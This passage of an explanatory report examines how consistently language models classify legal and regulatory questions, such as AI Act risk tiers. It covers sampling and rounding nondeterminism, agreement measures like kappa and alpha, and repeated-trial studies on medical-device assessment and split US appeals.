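# Consistency of Language Models in Legal and Regulatory Classification

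## What legal classification is, and what it means to be consistent at it

Legal classification means assigning facts to a category that is defined by a legal rule and carries legal consequences. Insurers do it when they decide whether a clause covers a claim, and judges do it when they decide which party should win. Under the European Union's AI Act, a 2024 law that regulates AI products according to the risks they pose, a company that sells an AI system in the EU also has to work out which risk tier the system belongs to. Lawyers and companies increasingly put such questions to large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A model can give the same answer each time it is asked the same question and still be wrong.

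In a hypothetical example, a software company sells a tool that reads job applicants' CVs, extracts the dates of each job into a table for recruiters, and flags any gap longer than six months. It does not score or rank applicants. Is the tool high-risk under the AI Act?

There is a decent argument for either classification. AI for recruiting or selecting people is on the Act's list of high-risk uses, so the tool is high-risk unless the company can find an exception. One exception covers systems that perform only a "narrow procedural task". In its draft examples, the European Commission, the EU's executive body, exempts software that organises the information in CVs into a searchable database, but not software that runs background checks on applicants and alerts recruiters to possible problems, such as unexplained employment gaps. The invented CV tool does something close to the first job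 and a small part of the second. The Commission's background checker may also search credit data and social media, which the CV tool never uses.

The classification therefore depends largely on whether a flag is arithmetic on dates, which is clerical work, or a remark about the applicant, which is an evaluation of a person. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) give some support to both readings: software that flags incomplete forms can still count as procedural, while software that labels material "useful" or "less useful" for the human assessor probably cannot. If the tool evaluates an applicant's reliability or behaviour from personal data, it is profiling, and the company cannot rely on any exception.

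### Crisp rules, vague rules and what hangs on the label

Some legal rules are crisp, meaning anyone who has the facts can apply them and get the same result. The AI Act contains a few. For example, police may use live facial recognition in public places to find a suspect only if, among other conditions, the offence carries a maximum prison term of at least four years. A clerk can look up the maximum term in the criminal code. The phrase "narrow procedural task" is not crisp, because someone could know every line of the CV tool's code and still not know whether the phrase applies to it.

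Mik (2024), in *Caveat Lector*, cites a comparison made by John Roberts, the Chief Justice of the United States. Cameras can replace line judges in tennis because "the ball either did or did not hit the line", whereas legal decisions often fall in grey areas that call for judgment. Mik argues that when a legal question has several acceptable answers, it is hard to mark a model's answer as right or wrong, and hard to decide what to teach the model. Newer models have made much of Mik's wider pessimism about what models can do outdated, but this point still holds because it is about law.

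Legislators have a reason to write vaguely. A law on AI has to cover products that nobody has built yet, and a fixed threshold would miss some of them and encourage companies to design around it. Vague wording leaves more to the judgment of whoever applies the rule, but some cases are still easy. An interview scheduler is plainly procedural and a program that ranks candidates is plainly high-risk, under the same wording that leaves the CV tool in doubt. So careful classifiers, human or machine, will probably disagree mostly on borderline cases, and a test made up of easy cases is weak evidence of how they handle those.

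Official examples settle some doubtful cases but not all, and they are not always consistent. The Commission's draft guidelines call the CV database a "narrow procedural task" but cite the provision of the Act that covers preparatory tasks, which is a separate exception. The guidelines are also not binding. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard points out that only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively, though national regulators will probably follow the Commission.

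The Act has four risk tiers. The top tier is prohibited practices. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview lists nine, including social scoring and, most recently, "nudification" apps. The second tier is high-risk systems, which the law permits subject to conditions. These are safety components of regulated products, such products themselves, or systems for listed uses such as recruitment, credit scoring and exam marking. The third tier is systems subject to transparency duties, such as chatbots, whose users must be told that they are dealing with a machine. The fourth tier, minimal or no risk, covers all other systems, and none of the rules for the other three tiers apply to it. According to the Commission, most AI systems pose limited or no risk, which puts them in the lower two tiers.

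The CV tool is either high-risk or covered by an exception, and the two classifications carry different duties. Under the Act as amended in July 2026 (marked up by the law firm Osborne Clarke, 2026), the provider of a high-risk system must run a risk management process, test the system against metrics fixed in advance and keep technical documentation. A provider that relies on an exception must instead write down its reasoning before the product goes on sale, register the system and give the reasoning to a regulator on request. Fines for non-compliance can reach €15 million or 3% of global annual turnover, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026). The high-risk duties for listed uses such as recruitment apply from 2 December 2027, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a regularly updated timeline. A company that wrongly decides now that its tool is not high-risk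 would discover the mistake after building the product around that decision. The opposite mistake would leave it paying for compliance work the Act doesn't require.

### How a language model arrives at a label

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. The network takes in the question and whatever the model has already written, and computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. Software turns the scores into probabilities, picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the computation again. The verdict on the CV tool is one or a few of these tokens, usually near the end of the answer.

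Temperature is a setting that controls how the scores become probabilities. If token i has score zᵢ and the temperature is T, its probability is

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T),

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Suppose that the model has reached its verdict and only two tokens are in the running, "high" and "not", with "high" one point ahead. At a temperature of 1, "high" has a probability of 73%. Halving the temperature to 0.5 raises that to 88%, and doubling it to 2 lowers it to 62%. As T shrinks towards zero the leading token takes everything, and in practice software treats a setting of zero as an instruction to pick the top token every time.

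At a temperature of 1, twenty runs of the CV-tool question would produce about fifteen verdicts of "high-risk" and five of "not". Setting the temperature to zero reduces this variation but doesn't eliminate it. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025), in *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, sent identical legal questions to three leading models of 2024 at temperature zero and still got opposite answers to some of them. The likely causes lie in how companies run the models. Even when the setting works as intended, it doesn't change the model's scores. The two answers are still only one point apart, but repeated runs no longer reveal the 27% chance of "not" that the model shows at a temperature of 1.

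When a model reasons before it answers, the probability of the last token no longer reveals the role of chance, because the random variation occurs earlier, in the reasoning. If an early sentence happens to describe the gap flag as "a calculation on dates", the rest of the analysis will tend to follow from that description, and the probability of "not" may be close to 100% by the time the model gives its verdict. A different early sentence can lead just as firmly to "high".

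### Five properties that "consistent" can mean

Blair-Stanek and Van Durme define stability as the share of repeated, identical queries that return the most common answer. In their example, which also fits the CV tool, a model asked the same question twenty times gives one answer fourteen times and the other six, so its stability is 14/20, or 70%. A model is unstable on a question if its stability is below 100%. The lowest possible stability is 50% with two possible answers and 25% with four tiers. The number of repeats matters because a model that gives the minority answer 5% of the time will still return twenty identical answers in about 36% of twenty-run tests (0.95^20). Twenty identical answers are therefore weaker evidence of stability than they look.

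A model is insensitive to wording if it gives the same answer when the request is reworded but the facts and the legal question stay the same. If its answer changes, it shows prompt sensitivity. "Flags any gap longer than six months" and "marks breaks in employment of more than half a year" describe the same tool, so a model should classify them alike. "Flags suspicious gaps" adds a judgement about the applicant, so a different answer there may be good legal reasoning. Rewording is harder to separate from a change in the facts in this field than in most, because under the Act the tier depends on the system's intended purpose as its provider defines it, which makes the provider's description part of the facts.

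A model agrees with experts when its answer matches the reference label, the answer researchers score it against, and it is correct when its answer matches what the law requires. Researchers can usually measure only agreement and hope that it stands in for correctness. The two could easily differ for the CV tool: three lawyers out of five might say "not high-risk", and the Court of Justice might say otherwise some years later. Until a court rules, "correct" means something like "the answer with the best legal reasons behind it", and people can reasonably disagree about which answer that is.

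Calibration is the match between confidence and correctness. If a model is calibrated, about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. Calibration is therefore a property of a batch of answers, and nobody can check it on the CV tool alone. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme, following earlier work by Lin and colleagues, stress that it is also distinct from stability, because confidence concerns a single answer and stability concerns the spread of answers over many calls. But the two constrain each other. Suppose a model splits fourteen to six on the CV tool and, when asked, gives its own answer a 95% probability in every run. At most fourteen of those twenty answers can be right, whichever side the law is on. Over a collection of such questions, the model's accuracy cannot exceed 70%, so its stated confidence is too high, and we can tell this without knowing any of the correct labels.

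A model can have some of these properties and lack others. For example, it can be consistent just by ignoring the question. Suppose 10 of 100 products are high-risk, and a model answers "not high-risk, 90% sure" for every product. Its answer never changes when the question is reworded, so it is perfectly stable. It is also perfectly calibrated, because its accuracy matches its stated confidence of 90%. But it misses every high-risk product, and if the CV tool is one of them, the company will get the same wrong label every time it asks.

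A model can also be inconsistent but usually correct. If the right answer is "high-risk" and a model returns it in fourteen of twenty runs, a user who took the majority answer from several runs would probably get the right one. A model might also return "high-risk" in all twenty runs under one phrasing and "not high-risk" in all twenty under another. Someone who tested only repeated runs of the same phrasing would rate that model as fully consistent.

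Stable wrong answers also occur in practice. In *Beyond accuracy*, Yorke (2026) had one model, GPT-4o, sort 1,200 questions put to the British Prime Minister into 21 policy topics under eight configurations. A configuration is the combination of model version, prompt, examples, decoding settings, output format and rule for reading off the answer that produces a label. On 191 of the 1,199 questions with complete results, all eight configurations gave the same label, but the human coders had given a different one. Some of these will be shared errors, meaning wrong labels on which runs or models agree. Others may reflect mistakes in the human coding or questions with no single right answer. When one MP asked about a women's refuge that was short of money, the coders filed the question under law and crime, while three configurations chose social welfare. Either label seems reasonable.

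Separate models can share errors too. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme drew their questions from American appeals in which one judge had dissented. They found that GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 picked the same winner 79% of the time, but each picked the actual winner only 53 or 54% of the time. The models may have learned similar patterns from similar training texts, or the five-paragraph summaries used in place of the full case files may have biased both in the same direction. Either way, a second model's agreement is weaker evidence than a second independent opinion.

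### Measuring agreement

Raw agreement is the share of cases on which two sets of labels match. It flatters anyone who works with a lopsided mix of cases. Suppose that a company runs a model twice over 100 AI systems, with these results:

| | Run B: high-risk | Run B: not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run A: high-risk | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Run A: not | 5 | 85 | 90 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

Both runs labeled the same 5 systems "high-risk" and the same 85 "not", so raw agreement is 90%. Most of that agreement comes from the 85 easy cases. Of the 15 systems that at least one run called high-risk, both runs did so for only 5.

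Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement that two raters would reach by luck. Each run uses "high-risk" 10% of the time. If the runs handed out labels at random at those rates, they would both say "high-risk" in 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of cases and both say "not" in 0.9 × 0.9 = 81%, which makes chance agreement 82%. With pₒ for observed and pₑ for chance agreement,

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ) = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.44.

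Kappa is 1 when agreement is perfect and 0 when it is no better than chance, so these two runs are a little under halfway from chance to perfect agreement.

Kappa depends on the mix of cases, so it is risky to compare kappas between a study where high-risk systems are rare and one where they make up half the sample. If the runs had agreed on 45 "high-risk" and 45 "not", with the same ten disagreements, raw agreement would still be 90%, but chance agreement would drop to 50% and kappa would rise to 0.80. The model that always answers "not high-risk" has a kappa of exactly 0 against the correct labels, despite its 90% accuracy. If it is compared with a second run of itself, kappa is undefined because the formula gives zero divided by zero.

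Cohen's kappa also takes exactly two raters. Someone who repeats a question twenty times, or who loses a few outputs on the way, can use Krippendorff's alpha, which starts from disagreement:

α = 1 − Dₒ/Dₑ.

Here Dₒ is the observed disagreement and Dₑ is the disagreement expected if all the labels were pooled and reassigned at random. In the example, the pool holds 200 labels, 20 of them "high-risk". Two labels drawn at random differ 18.1% of the time, while the runs differ 10% of the time, so alpha is about 0.45, almost the same as kappa. Alpha works with any number of raters and with missing labels. It can also weight disagreements by size, which suits risk tiers if they are treated as ordered, because a split between "prohibited" and "no duties" then counts as more serious than one between neighbouring tiers.

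These figures are not the same as stability. If a model has a 70% chance of saying "high-risk" on each run, two runs will match only 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²). The reported amount of change can also depend heavily on the measure. In Yorke's five runs of one unchanged configuration, a pair of runs differed on 2.78% of labels on average, while 5.42% of the questions changed label at least once.

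The remaining term, predictive multiplicity, means that several equally accurate models or configurations disagree about individual cases. Yorke's eight configurations are an example. Their accuracies ranged from 68.2% to 70.3%, with no statistically significant differences among them, but they gave conflicting labels on 24.3% of the questions.

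## Why the same question can get different answers

Even when Yorke kept the configuration the same, about one question in twenty changed label at least once over five runs. The simplest cause of such changes is deliberate sampling at a temperature above zero. Companies have good reasons to allow this. Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) point out in *Stochastic CHAOS* that always taking the most likely token tends to produce repetitive text, and that models do better at mathematics when they sample several chains of reasoning and take the most common answer.

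Users could once switch the sampling off by setting the temperature to zero, but many newer models don't allow it. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme note that OpenAI fixed the temperature of o1, an early reasoning model, at 1. In *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models deterministic*, Suzuki (2026) tested fourteen commercial deployments in October 2026, counting a model separately for each service used to reach it, such as its maker's or a cloud company's. Eight rejected a temperature of zero. Google's four accepted the setting, but according to Google's documentation it has no effect. That left only the two deployments of Claude Haiku 4.5, an older small model from Anthropic.

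Some companies also let users set a seed, a number that fixes the sequence of random draws. But according to Joshi and colleagues, OpenAI promises only "mostly consistent" results with a seed, because results also vary for other reasons.

### Why temperature zero does not guarantee repetition

Computers keep a limited number of digits and round after each step, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, and adding the second 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,000 + 8 = 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010.

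Models often run in BF16, a 16-bit number format that keeps fewer than three significant decimal digits. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) show in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* that adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 in that order gives about 1.0078 in this format, but adding the 1 before the 0.0027 gives exactly 1. A model computes a great many sums like this, most of them much longer, for every token it writes.

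*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 post from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, argues that the graphics processors (GPUs) running the models are mostly not the cause of the changes in order. People often blame GPUs because they have many cores working at once, and the order of addition might depend on which core finishes first. But the same large matrix multiplication, run 1,000 times on a GPU, gave identical bits every time.

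The post attributes the differences to batching instead. A server collects requests from many users and processes them in batches. When a batch is large, each core can compute one user's sum alone. When a batch is small, this would leave some cores idle, so the software splits each sum among several cores and adds up the partial results. The split changes the order of addition and therefore the rounding. If the server received exactly the same mixture of requests again, it would return the same answers. But users can't control what others are asking at the same time, so the server looks random to each of them.

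Hardware and batch size can also change a model's answers. Yuan and colleagues ran four small models with greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely token, on every combination of two GPU types, two GPU counts and three batch sizes. Across the twelve set-ups, one reasoning model's score on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points, and the length of its answers varied by about 9,000 tokens. The AIME has only 30 problems, so one changed answer moves the score by more than 3 points. On a 500-problem test, the same model's score varied by only about 1 point, but a score can stay steady while individual answers change from right to wrong and from wrong to right.

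Users of a commercial service can't choose the hardware their model runs on, and sometimes can't choose which company runs it. Grayzel (2026), in *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*, used openly published models through OpenRouter, which sends each request to one of a changing pool of hosts. One model's agreement with human graders ranged from 83% to 88% over four runs. Some of that variation came from ordinary sampling, and Grayzel could not say how much came from the routing. Grayzel recommends choosing one host and logging which host served each request.

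*Same Prompt, Different Answer* (Rover, Siqueira et al., 2026) compared commercial services with models on local machines, at temperature zero and with fixed seeds. The services reproduced their own output exactly 22.1% of the time, and the local models did so 95.6% of the time. A machine that handles one request at a time has a constant batch size, which probably explains much of the gap. A single changed word counts as a failure, so the 22.1% figure is weak evidence of how often a label would change.

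### From a rounding error to a different label

Most rounding differences have no visible effect because the most probable token has a large enough lead to stay first. When two tokens are nearly tied, though, rounding can change which one the model picks. In one case recorded by Yuan and colleagues, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%, and wrote "know". In another run, "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%, and the model wrote "have".

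BF16 is coarse enough that a rounding error can cause a shift this large. The ratio of the two probabilities in the first run is 1.133, which corresponds to a difference of 0.125 between the tokens' scores (e^0.125 ≈ 1.133). Between 16 and 32, neighbouring BF16 numbers are 0.125 apart. If the scores fell in that range, the two runs differed by a single rounding step.

When one word changes, the model generates the rest of the answer from the changed text, so everything that follows can change too. Thinking Machines Lab asked one model 1,000 times, at temperature zero, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman". The first 102 tokens were the same in every answer. At the 103rd, 992 answers put the physicist's birthplace in "Queens, New York" and 8 in "New York City". Both are true, but the answers diverged further after that, and the 1,000 runs produced 80 different answers.

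In the CV-tool question, the near-tie might occur at the word that first describes the gap flag, and that word can determine the classification. A model that reasons at length encounters more near-ties before it reaches the label, and Yuan and colleagues found that the top two tokens often have similar probabilities in reasoning models.

Many chains of reasoning that diverge still reach the same final answer. In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) changed only the load on a server and found that the model's answer changed on 33 of 1,319 school mathematics problems, or 2.5%. School mathematics problems have right answers, which different chains of reasoning tend to reach. Different chains are less likely to agree on a borderline legal question, so rounding might well change more of the answers there, but this experiment didn't test that.

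### Changes behind the model's name

A provider can also replace the model behind a name. In early October 2026, when Suzuki sent requests to "gemini-3.5-flash" through Google's Gemini API, the responses were labelled as coming from that model. On 13 October, responses to requests using the same name were labelled gemini-3.6-flash, while Google's other route still served the older model. Google had announced the change in its release notes five days earlier, but a company whose software read only the answers would have started classifying products with a different model without noticing.

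Asking for a dated version, such as the gpt-4o-2024-11-20 that Blair-Stanek and Van Durme used, reduces this risk but does not remove it. Providers retire dated versions at a few months' notice and can change how they run a model without changing its name.

Users can watch for such changes from outside. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, request a single token of output and record the log probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities the model gives to candidate tokens. These vary a little between requests, but their averages should stay the same unless the model changes. The test can detect a single step of fine-tuning (one small adjustment to the model's weights) and costs about a thousandth as much as earlier methods. It works only if the provider reveals log probabilities, and a positive result doesn't show which labels, if any, have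 changed.

### Making the computation repeatable

An organisation can avoid most of these problems by running its own copy of a model with open weights, meaning one whose developer has published the numbers that define it. Nobody else can then swap the model, and the organisation chooses the hardware and settings. Batching can still change the answers if several people use the server at once.

Rounding less makes results more consistent. When Yuan and colleagues switched from BF16 to a 32-bit format, the variation in accuracy across their twelve set-ups fell to less than half a percentage point on every test they tabulated, and often to zero. The 32-bit format takes more memory and computation, so they proposed a compromise called LayerCast, which stores the weights in 16 bits and calculates in 32.

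Batch-invariant computation still rounds, but it adds the numbers for a request in the same order however many other requests share its batch. The hardest step to make batch-invariant is attention, in which the model combines information from all the earlier text. Ordinary software divides that text evenly among however many cores are free, so 1,000 tokens might become four pieces of 250 one time and two of 500 another. Thinking Machines Lab fixed the size of the pieces, so 1,000 tokens always become three pieces of 256 and one of 232. With this and similar changes elsewhere, all 1,000 Feynman answers were identical.

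The first version took 55 seconds to run a test batch that took 26 seconds with standard settings. Some improvements cut that to 42 seconds. Two widely used open-source programs for running models, vLLM and SGLang, now offer modes of this kind. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how SGLang built on the lab's work.

These deterministic modes do not always produce identical scores. *Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) compared raw scores bit by bit while varying the batch, how the server split the prompt, and its reuse of earlier computations. With a small Llama model, three of the four deterministic set-ups matched every time. With a small Gemma model, all four had mismatches on every kind of test. A mismatch in the last bit of a score usually won't change the label, so this test is much stricter than a legal user needs. Still,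 a setting called "deterministic" needs to be checked on the actual model. Qin and colleagues' own program, also called Vosti, passed all 5,488 comparisons, and they supply a machine-checked proof that it should.

Speed is becoming a weaker objection to deterministic inference. Xin and colleagues noticed that many fast routines are already batch-invariant, and that results vary because the software switches between routines as the batch changes. Their system, Detent, fixes the choice of routines in advance. After tuning for the expected traffic, it takes 1.04 to 1.17 times as long per token as the standard settings, compared with 1.67 to 10.3 times for the existing deterministic modes. A bigger obstacle is that customers of a commercial service can't choose how the company runs the model.

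Such a customer can store the first answer and return it whenever the same request arrives. This guarantees the same answer to identical requests, even if the model would have answered differently each time, but it doesn't help if even one word of the request changes. The prompt caching that providers offer saves intermediate computations, but the model still writes a new answer. In Suzuki's tests of OpenAI's models, answers varied about as much with prompt caching as without it.

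### The medical-device study

Suzuki's paper is the most complete attempt so far to make a whole assessment repeatable. The task resembles a compliance check under the AI Act. A model reads public documents about a medical device and decides whether they show that the device meets a requirement, such as a minimum number of test measurements. It returns a label ("Satisfied", "Not satisfied" or "Cannot determine"), a short reason and quotations from the documents as evidence.

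Suzuki first tested seven commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, each through two routes. Every deployment received 70 prompts about blood glucose meters, five times on each of two consecutive days. The table shows how many prompts gave varying results within the first day, for some of the deployments and for an open-weight model that Suzuki ran in batch-invariant mode.

| Model and route | Label varied | Cited passages varied | Any text varied |
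|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna, Azure OpenAI | 18 | 25 | 70 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, Claude API | 11 | 23 | 70 |
| GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI API | 6 | 11 | 70 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude API | 4 | 11 | 31 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, Amazon Bedrock | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, Gemini API | 0 | 0 | 14 |
| Gemma 4 31B, Suzuki's own server | 0 | 0 | 0 |

No commercial deployment returned identical text across repeated runs of every prompt, and twelve of the fourteen changed at least one label over the two days. The evidence they cited varied more than the labels did. In one case, Claude Opus 5.5 had to decide whether a study had used at least two meters, with at least ten measurements per meter at each glucose level. One run cited a study with ten meters and answered "Satisfied". Another cited a different study in the same document, in which each meter had only two replicates, and answered "Not satisfied".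 The other three runs answered "Cannot determine".

The two routes to Claude Haiku 4.5 clearly differed in the passages cited and the text, but the difference in labels (four prompts against none) could be due to chance. Gemini 3.8 Flash gave each prompt the same label in all five runs on a given day, so a company that tested it on only one day would have called its labels stable. Overnight, however, one label changed on one route and two changed on the other. With only five runs per prompt, a zero in the table is still consistent with a chance of up to 45% that any given run would differ.

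Turning down the models' reasoning did not make their labels more consistent. Suzuki repeated the test with less reasoning on the eight deployments that allow this setting, and the number of prompts with varying labels rose in seven. For GPT-6 Luna, it rose from 14 to 42 through OpenAI and from 18 to 43 through Azure. However, a few dozen of those calls hit the length limit without producing a readable answer, which Suzuki counted as a change.

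None of this identifies the cause, because Suzuki could see the commercial services only from outside. A test of Gemma 4 31B on Suzuki's own server comes closer. It used temperature zero and eight concurrent streams of requests. With batch invariance on, all 350 answers were identical to those from one-at-a-time runs. When batch invariance was off and everything else was unchanged, the text varied on 58 of the 70 prompts and the label on 5. So rounding alone can change a label in this kind of work. Batch invariance made the run take 18% longer.

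Suzuki then built a full pipeline on that model. The pipeline extracts each document's text, using character recognition for scanned pages, and cuts it into chunks. It turns each chunk into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and retrieves the six chunks that best match the requirement. The model reads those six and writes its assessment. A fixed rule then checks each quotation against the source, and the pipeline records the result. It also stores a hash at every stage, a short code computed from the data that in practice changes if any part of the data changes.

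The main run covered 337 documents and 776 device-requirement pairs. Suzuki repeated it after interruptions, with the documents in a different order, with more work running in parallel, on another day, and on another machine with the same GPU model. Every hash matched. Four runs on a second set of documents, about infusion pumps, also matched one another.

Each stage needed its own fix. The text of 13 of 42 scanned documents changed when character recognition ran without batch invariance. When a standard search index was rebuilt with the documents in reverse order, it returned the same six chunks for only 5 of 33 queries. Even in batch-invariant mode, 6 labels changed in one run and 8 in another when the server ran eight items at once with a lower limit on how much prompt text it processes per step.

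With a pipeline like this, an organisation can change one thing, run everything again and list which assessments changed. Suzuki writes that "this study establishes reproducibility, not usefulness", as nobody checked how often the labels were right. Suzuki's employer sells the pipeline, and nobody outside the company has yet reproduced the results.

### One answer among several

Suzuki also ran the pipeline on a different model of GPU, an Nvidia H100. Of the 650 items for which the model received exactly the same prompt on both GPUs, 30 got different labels. Eleven days later, a second H100 machine reproduced the first one's results exactly. Each type of GPU therefore gives repeatable labels, but the two types disagree on about one item in 22. A manufacturer using the other type would get different labels for those items, for a reason unrelated to the device being classified or the rules.

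Joshi and colleagues object to deterministic computation because, they argue, a language model defines a probability for every possible answer, and a system that always returns the same answer hides the others. They would prefer systems to reproduce how often each answer occurs rather than the exact text of one answer.

Determinism can hide a split in a system's answers, but this objection seems too strong, because the split stays hidden only if the organisation asks its question with only one seed. Under Qin and colleagues' definition, a deterministic system must give the same output for the same prompt and the same state of the random-number generator. An organisation could therefore ask such a system its question with twenty recorded seeds, find that the answers split fourteen to six, and reproduce that split exactly a year later on the same set-up.

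If the CV tool has a 73% chance of being classified as "high-risk", as in the earlier illustration, about 27 in every 100 seeds would lead to "not high-risk" on a fully deterministic system. A company that keeps using one seed will get the same verdict every time, but it cannot tell from that verdict whether most other seeds would produce the same one.

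## Experiments that repeat the identical legal question

Asking a model the same question many times and counting its answers is the most direct way to find a split that a single answer would hide. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme did this with 500 disputes that had divided American judges. Other researchers have since run repeated trials of other legal tasks. Some found no variation, while one group found that two runs of a model agreed less with each other than two human experts did.

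### Five hundred split appeals

The disputes come from the federal Courts of Appeals, one level below the US Supreme Court. Three judges typically hear an appeal there, and they often all agree. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme excluded these unanimous cases. They also excluded cases with short opinions, which tend to be decided on simple procedural points, cases with long opinions, which are hard to summarise, and lawsuits under state law, which differs from state to state.

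OpenAI's o1 then condensed each case into a five-paragraph summary averaging 665 words. Three paragraphs give the facts and the other two give each side's best arguments. The researchers told o1 to present both sides with equal strength and to change the names, since the models had almost certainly seen the original opinions in training.

The researchers had each model reason through the question step by step, then used a follow-up prompt to ask which party should prevail. They ran every question twenty times at temperature zero, for 10,000 runs per model, and counted a question as unstable if even one answer differed. Because o1 was expensive, they tested it on only 50 of the questions.

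| Model | Unstable questions | Share (95% margin) | Agreement with the court |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 | 53 of 500 | 10.6% (± 2.7) | 52.9% |
| GPT-4o | 215 of 500 | 43.0% (± 4.3) | 53.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 252 of 500 | 50.4% (± 4.4) | 46.4% |
| o1 (temperature 1) | 14 of 50 | 28% (± 12) | not reported |

These figures are out of date, because all four models are from 2024 and their makers have released several generations since. Even in 2024, the rates for the three main models differed almost fivefold, so no single rate described language models in general. The o1 model ran at a temperature of 1, which should make answers vary more, so it is surprising that it was unstable on a smaller share of questions than GPT-4o. If the two models were equally unstable, a gap this large would arise by chance about 4% of the time.

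For GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5, a disproportionate number of the unstable questions had a stability just below 100%, meaning that only one or two answers in twenty differed from the majority. Claude 3.5's unstable questions did not cluster there.

The models were mostly unstable on different questions. If their instability were unrelated, all three would be unstable on about 11.5 questions (500 × 0.106 × 0.430 × 0.504). They were all unstable on 24, and the correlations between their stability scores ranged from 0.12 to 0.18, so instability in one model only weakly predicts instability in another. A stable answer is also weak evidence that the law is clear. Claude 3.5 gave the same answer all twenty times on 447 questions, and judges had disagreed on every one of them.

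Blair-Stanek and Van Durme report that GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 were slightly more accurate than chance and Gemini 1.5 slightly less, with a margin of error of about one percentage point. That margin treats all 10,000 runs as independent, but the twenty answers to each question are mostly the same. If each of the 500 questions is counted as one observation instead, the margin is about four points, and none of the three models clearly differs from chance. Low accuracy is unsurprising on cases that split the judges, especially when the summary presents both sides as equally strong. Claude 3.5 had a quarter as many unstable questions as GPT-4o but agreed with the courts no more often, which is more informative than the low scores themselves.

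The researchers also asked a legal expert to read pairs of answers in which the same model had picked opposite winners. The expert found no unsound legal analysis. The answers differed in the weight they gave to the arguments or interests on each side. One question on which all three models were unstable concerned a limit on commercial speech, which under US law must be "no more extensive than is necessary" to serve the state's interest. Each model found that the limit met this test in some answers and failed it in others, and ruled accordingly.

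This was one expert's opinion, and the paper does not give the number of pairs. But if it holds generally, it is a problem for human review, because a lawyer who carefully checks a single answer may find nothing wrong with it and have no reason to suspect that another run would have reached the opposite conclusion.

### How the choice of cases affects the rate

In *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave newer models a more ordinary case, which other researchers had written to test human judges. A passenger is badly hurt in a car accident, and a court values her pain, disfigurement and similar losses at $750,000. Nebraska law would let her recover all of it, but Kansas law, as the case presents it, caps such damages at $250,000. The model must decide which state's law applies.

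A court in Wyoming must apply the law of the state where the accident happened, which is a clear rule. A court in South Dakota must apply the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the dispute. That standard is vague, but the case's designers took it to mean the state where both parties lived. The case has eight versions, which differ in the court, the place of the accident and which party seems more sympathetic.

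Posner and Saran ran each version 25 times on GPT-5, with the temperature at its fixed value of 1. In all 200 runs, the model gave the answer the designers considered correct. Gemini 3 Pro also did so in every run. Older models did worse. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the expected answer in 92% of runs, GPT-4o in 90%, and o4-mini, a small reasoning model, in 79%. If GPT-5's chance of error was the same on every run, 200 runs without an error suggest that this chance is below about 1.5%.

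Since every model faced the same case, the newer ones seem steadier. But recent models are not steady on every task. In Suzuki's medical-device tests, most of the commercial deployments changed at least one label, including some that used models newer than GPT-5.

The kind of question probably explains much of the difference. *Prompting from the bench* (2025), a paper on how models interpret legal language, points out that predicting the winner of an appeal means considering every issue in the case. The car accident raises one issue, and the models received both sides' written arguments and the full text of the authorities those arguments cited. The simulated war-crimes appeal that Posner and Saran (2026) gave GPT-4o in *Judge AI* also depended mainly on one legal point, and the model followed whichever precedent they supplied. In the split appeals, by contrast, the models had only a short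 summary, written to make the two sides look equally strong.

The overall rate of instability depends on the mix of cases as well as on the model. Suppose a company has 1,000 products to classify, 100 of them as contestable as a split appeal. If its model is unstable on 43% of those and on 1% of the rest, it is unstable on 43 + 9 = 52 products, or 5.2%. A vendor could truthfully advertise the 5.2%, even though the rate for contestable products is 43%. The 43% is more relevant to the CV tool, which is a borderline case.

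GPT-4.1's results show that a model can be consistent without being accurate. This older model gave the expected answer in every South Dakota run and in none of the Wyoming runs, apparently because it applied the law of the state where the parties lived, whatever the court's own rule required. Its answer to each of the eight versions therefore never changed, and on four of them it was always wrong. Its overall score was 50%, which random guessing could also have produced.

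GPT-5's perfect record also needs qualification, because Posner and Saran doubt that the South Dakota standard has only one right answer. The authorities in the case file allow a court to depart from the law of the parties' home state for various reasons, and one human judge reasonably argued for doing so because of where the accident, the car rental and the medical treatment took place. GPT-5 chose the home state's law in all 100 South Dakota runs. If both answers are defensible, its consistency hides a real doubt about the law, which was visible in the split appeals because they produced both answers.

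### How many repeats are enough

A test can miss instability if it uses too few runs. Suppose that a question has two possible labels, and that each run independently returns the more common one with probability p. All n runs then agree with probability

pⁿ + (1 − p)ⁿ.

The first term is the chance that every run returns the common label, and the second is the chance that every run returns the rare one.

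| Chance of the common label on each run | 2 runs all agree | 5 runs all agree | 20 runs all agree |
|---|---|---|---|
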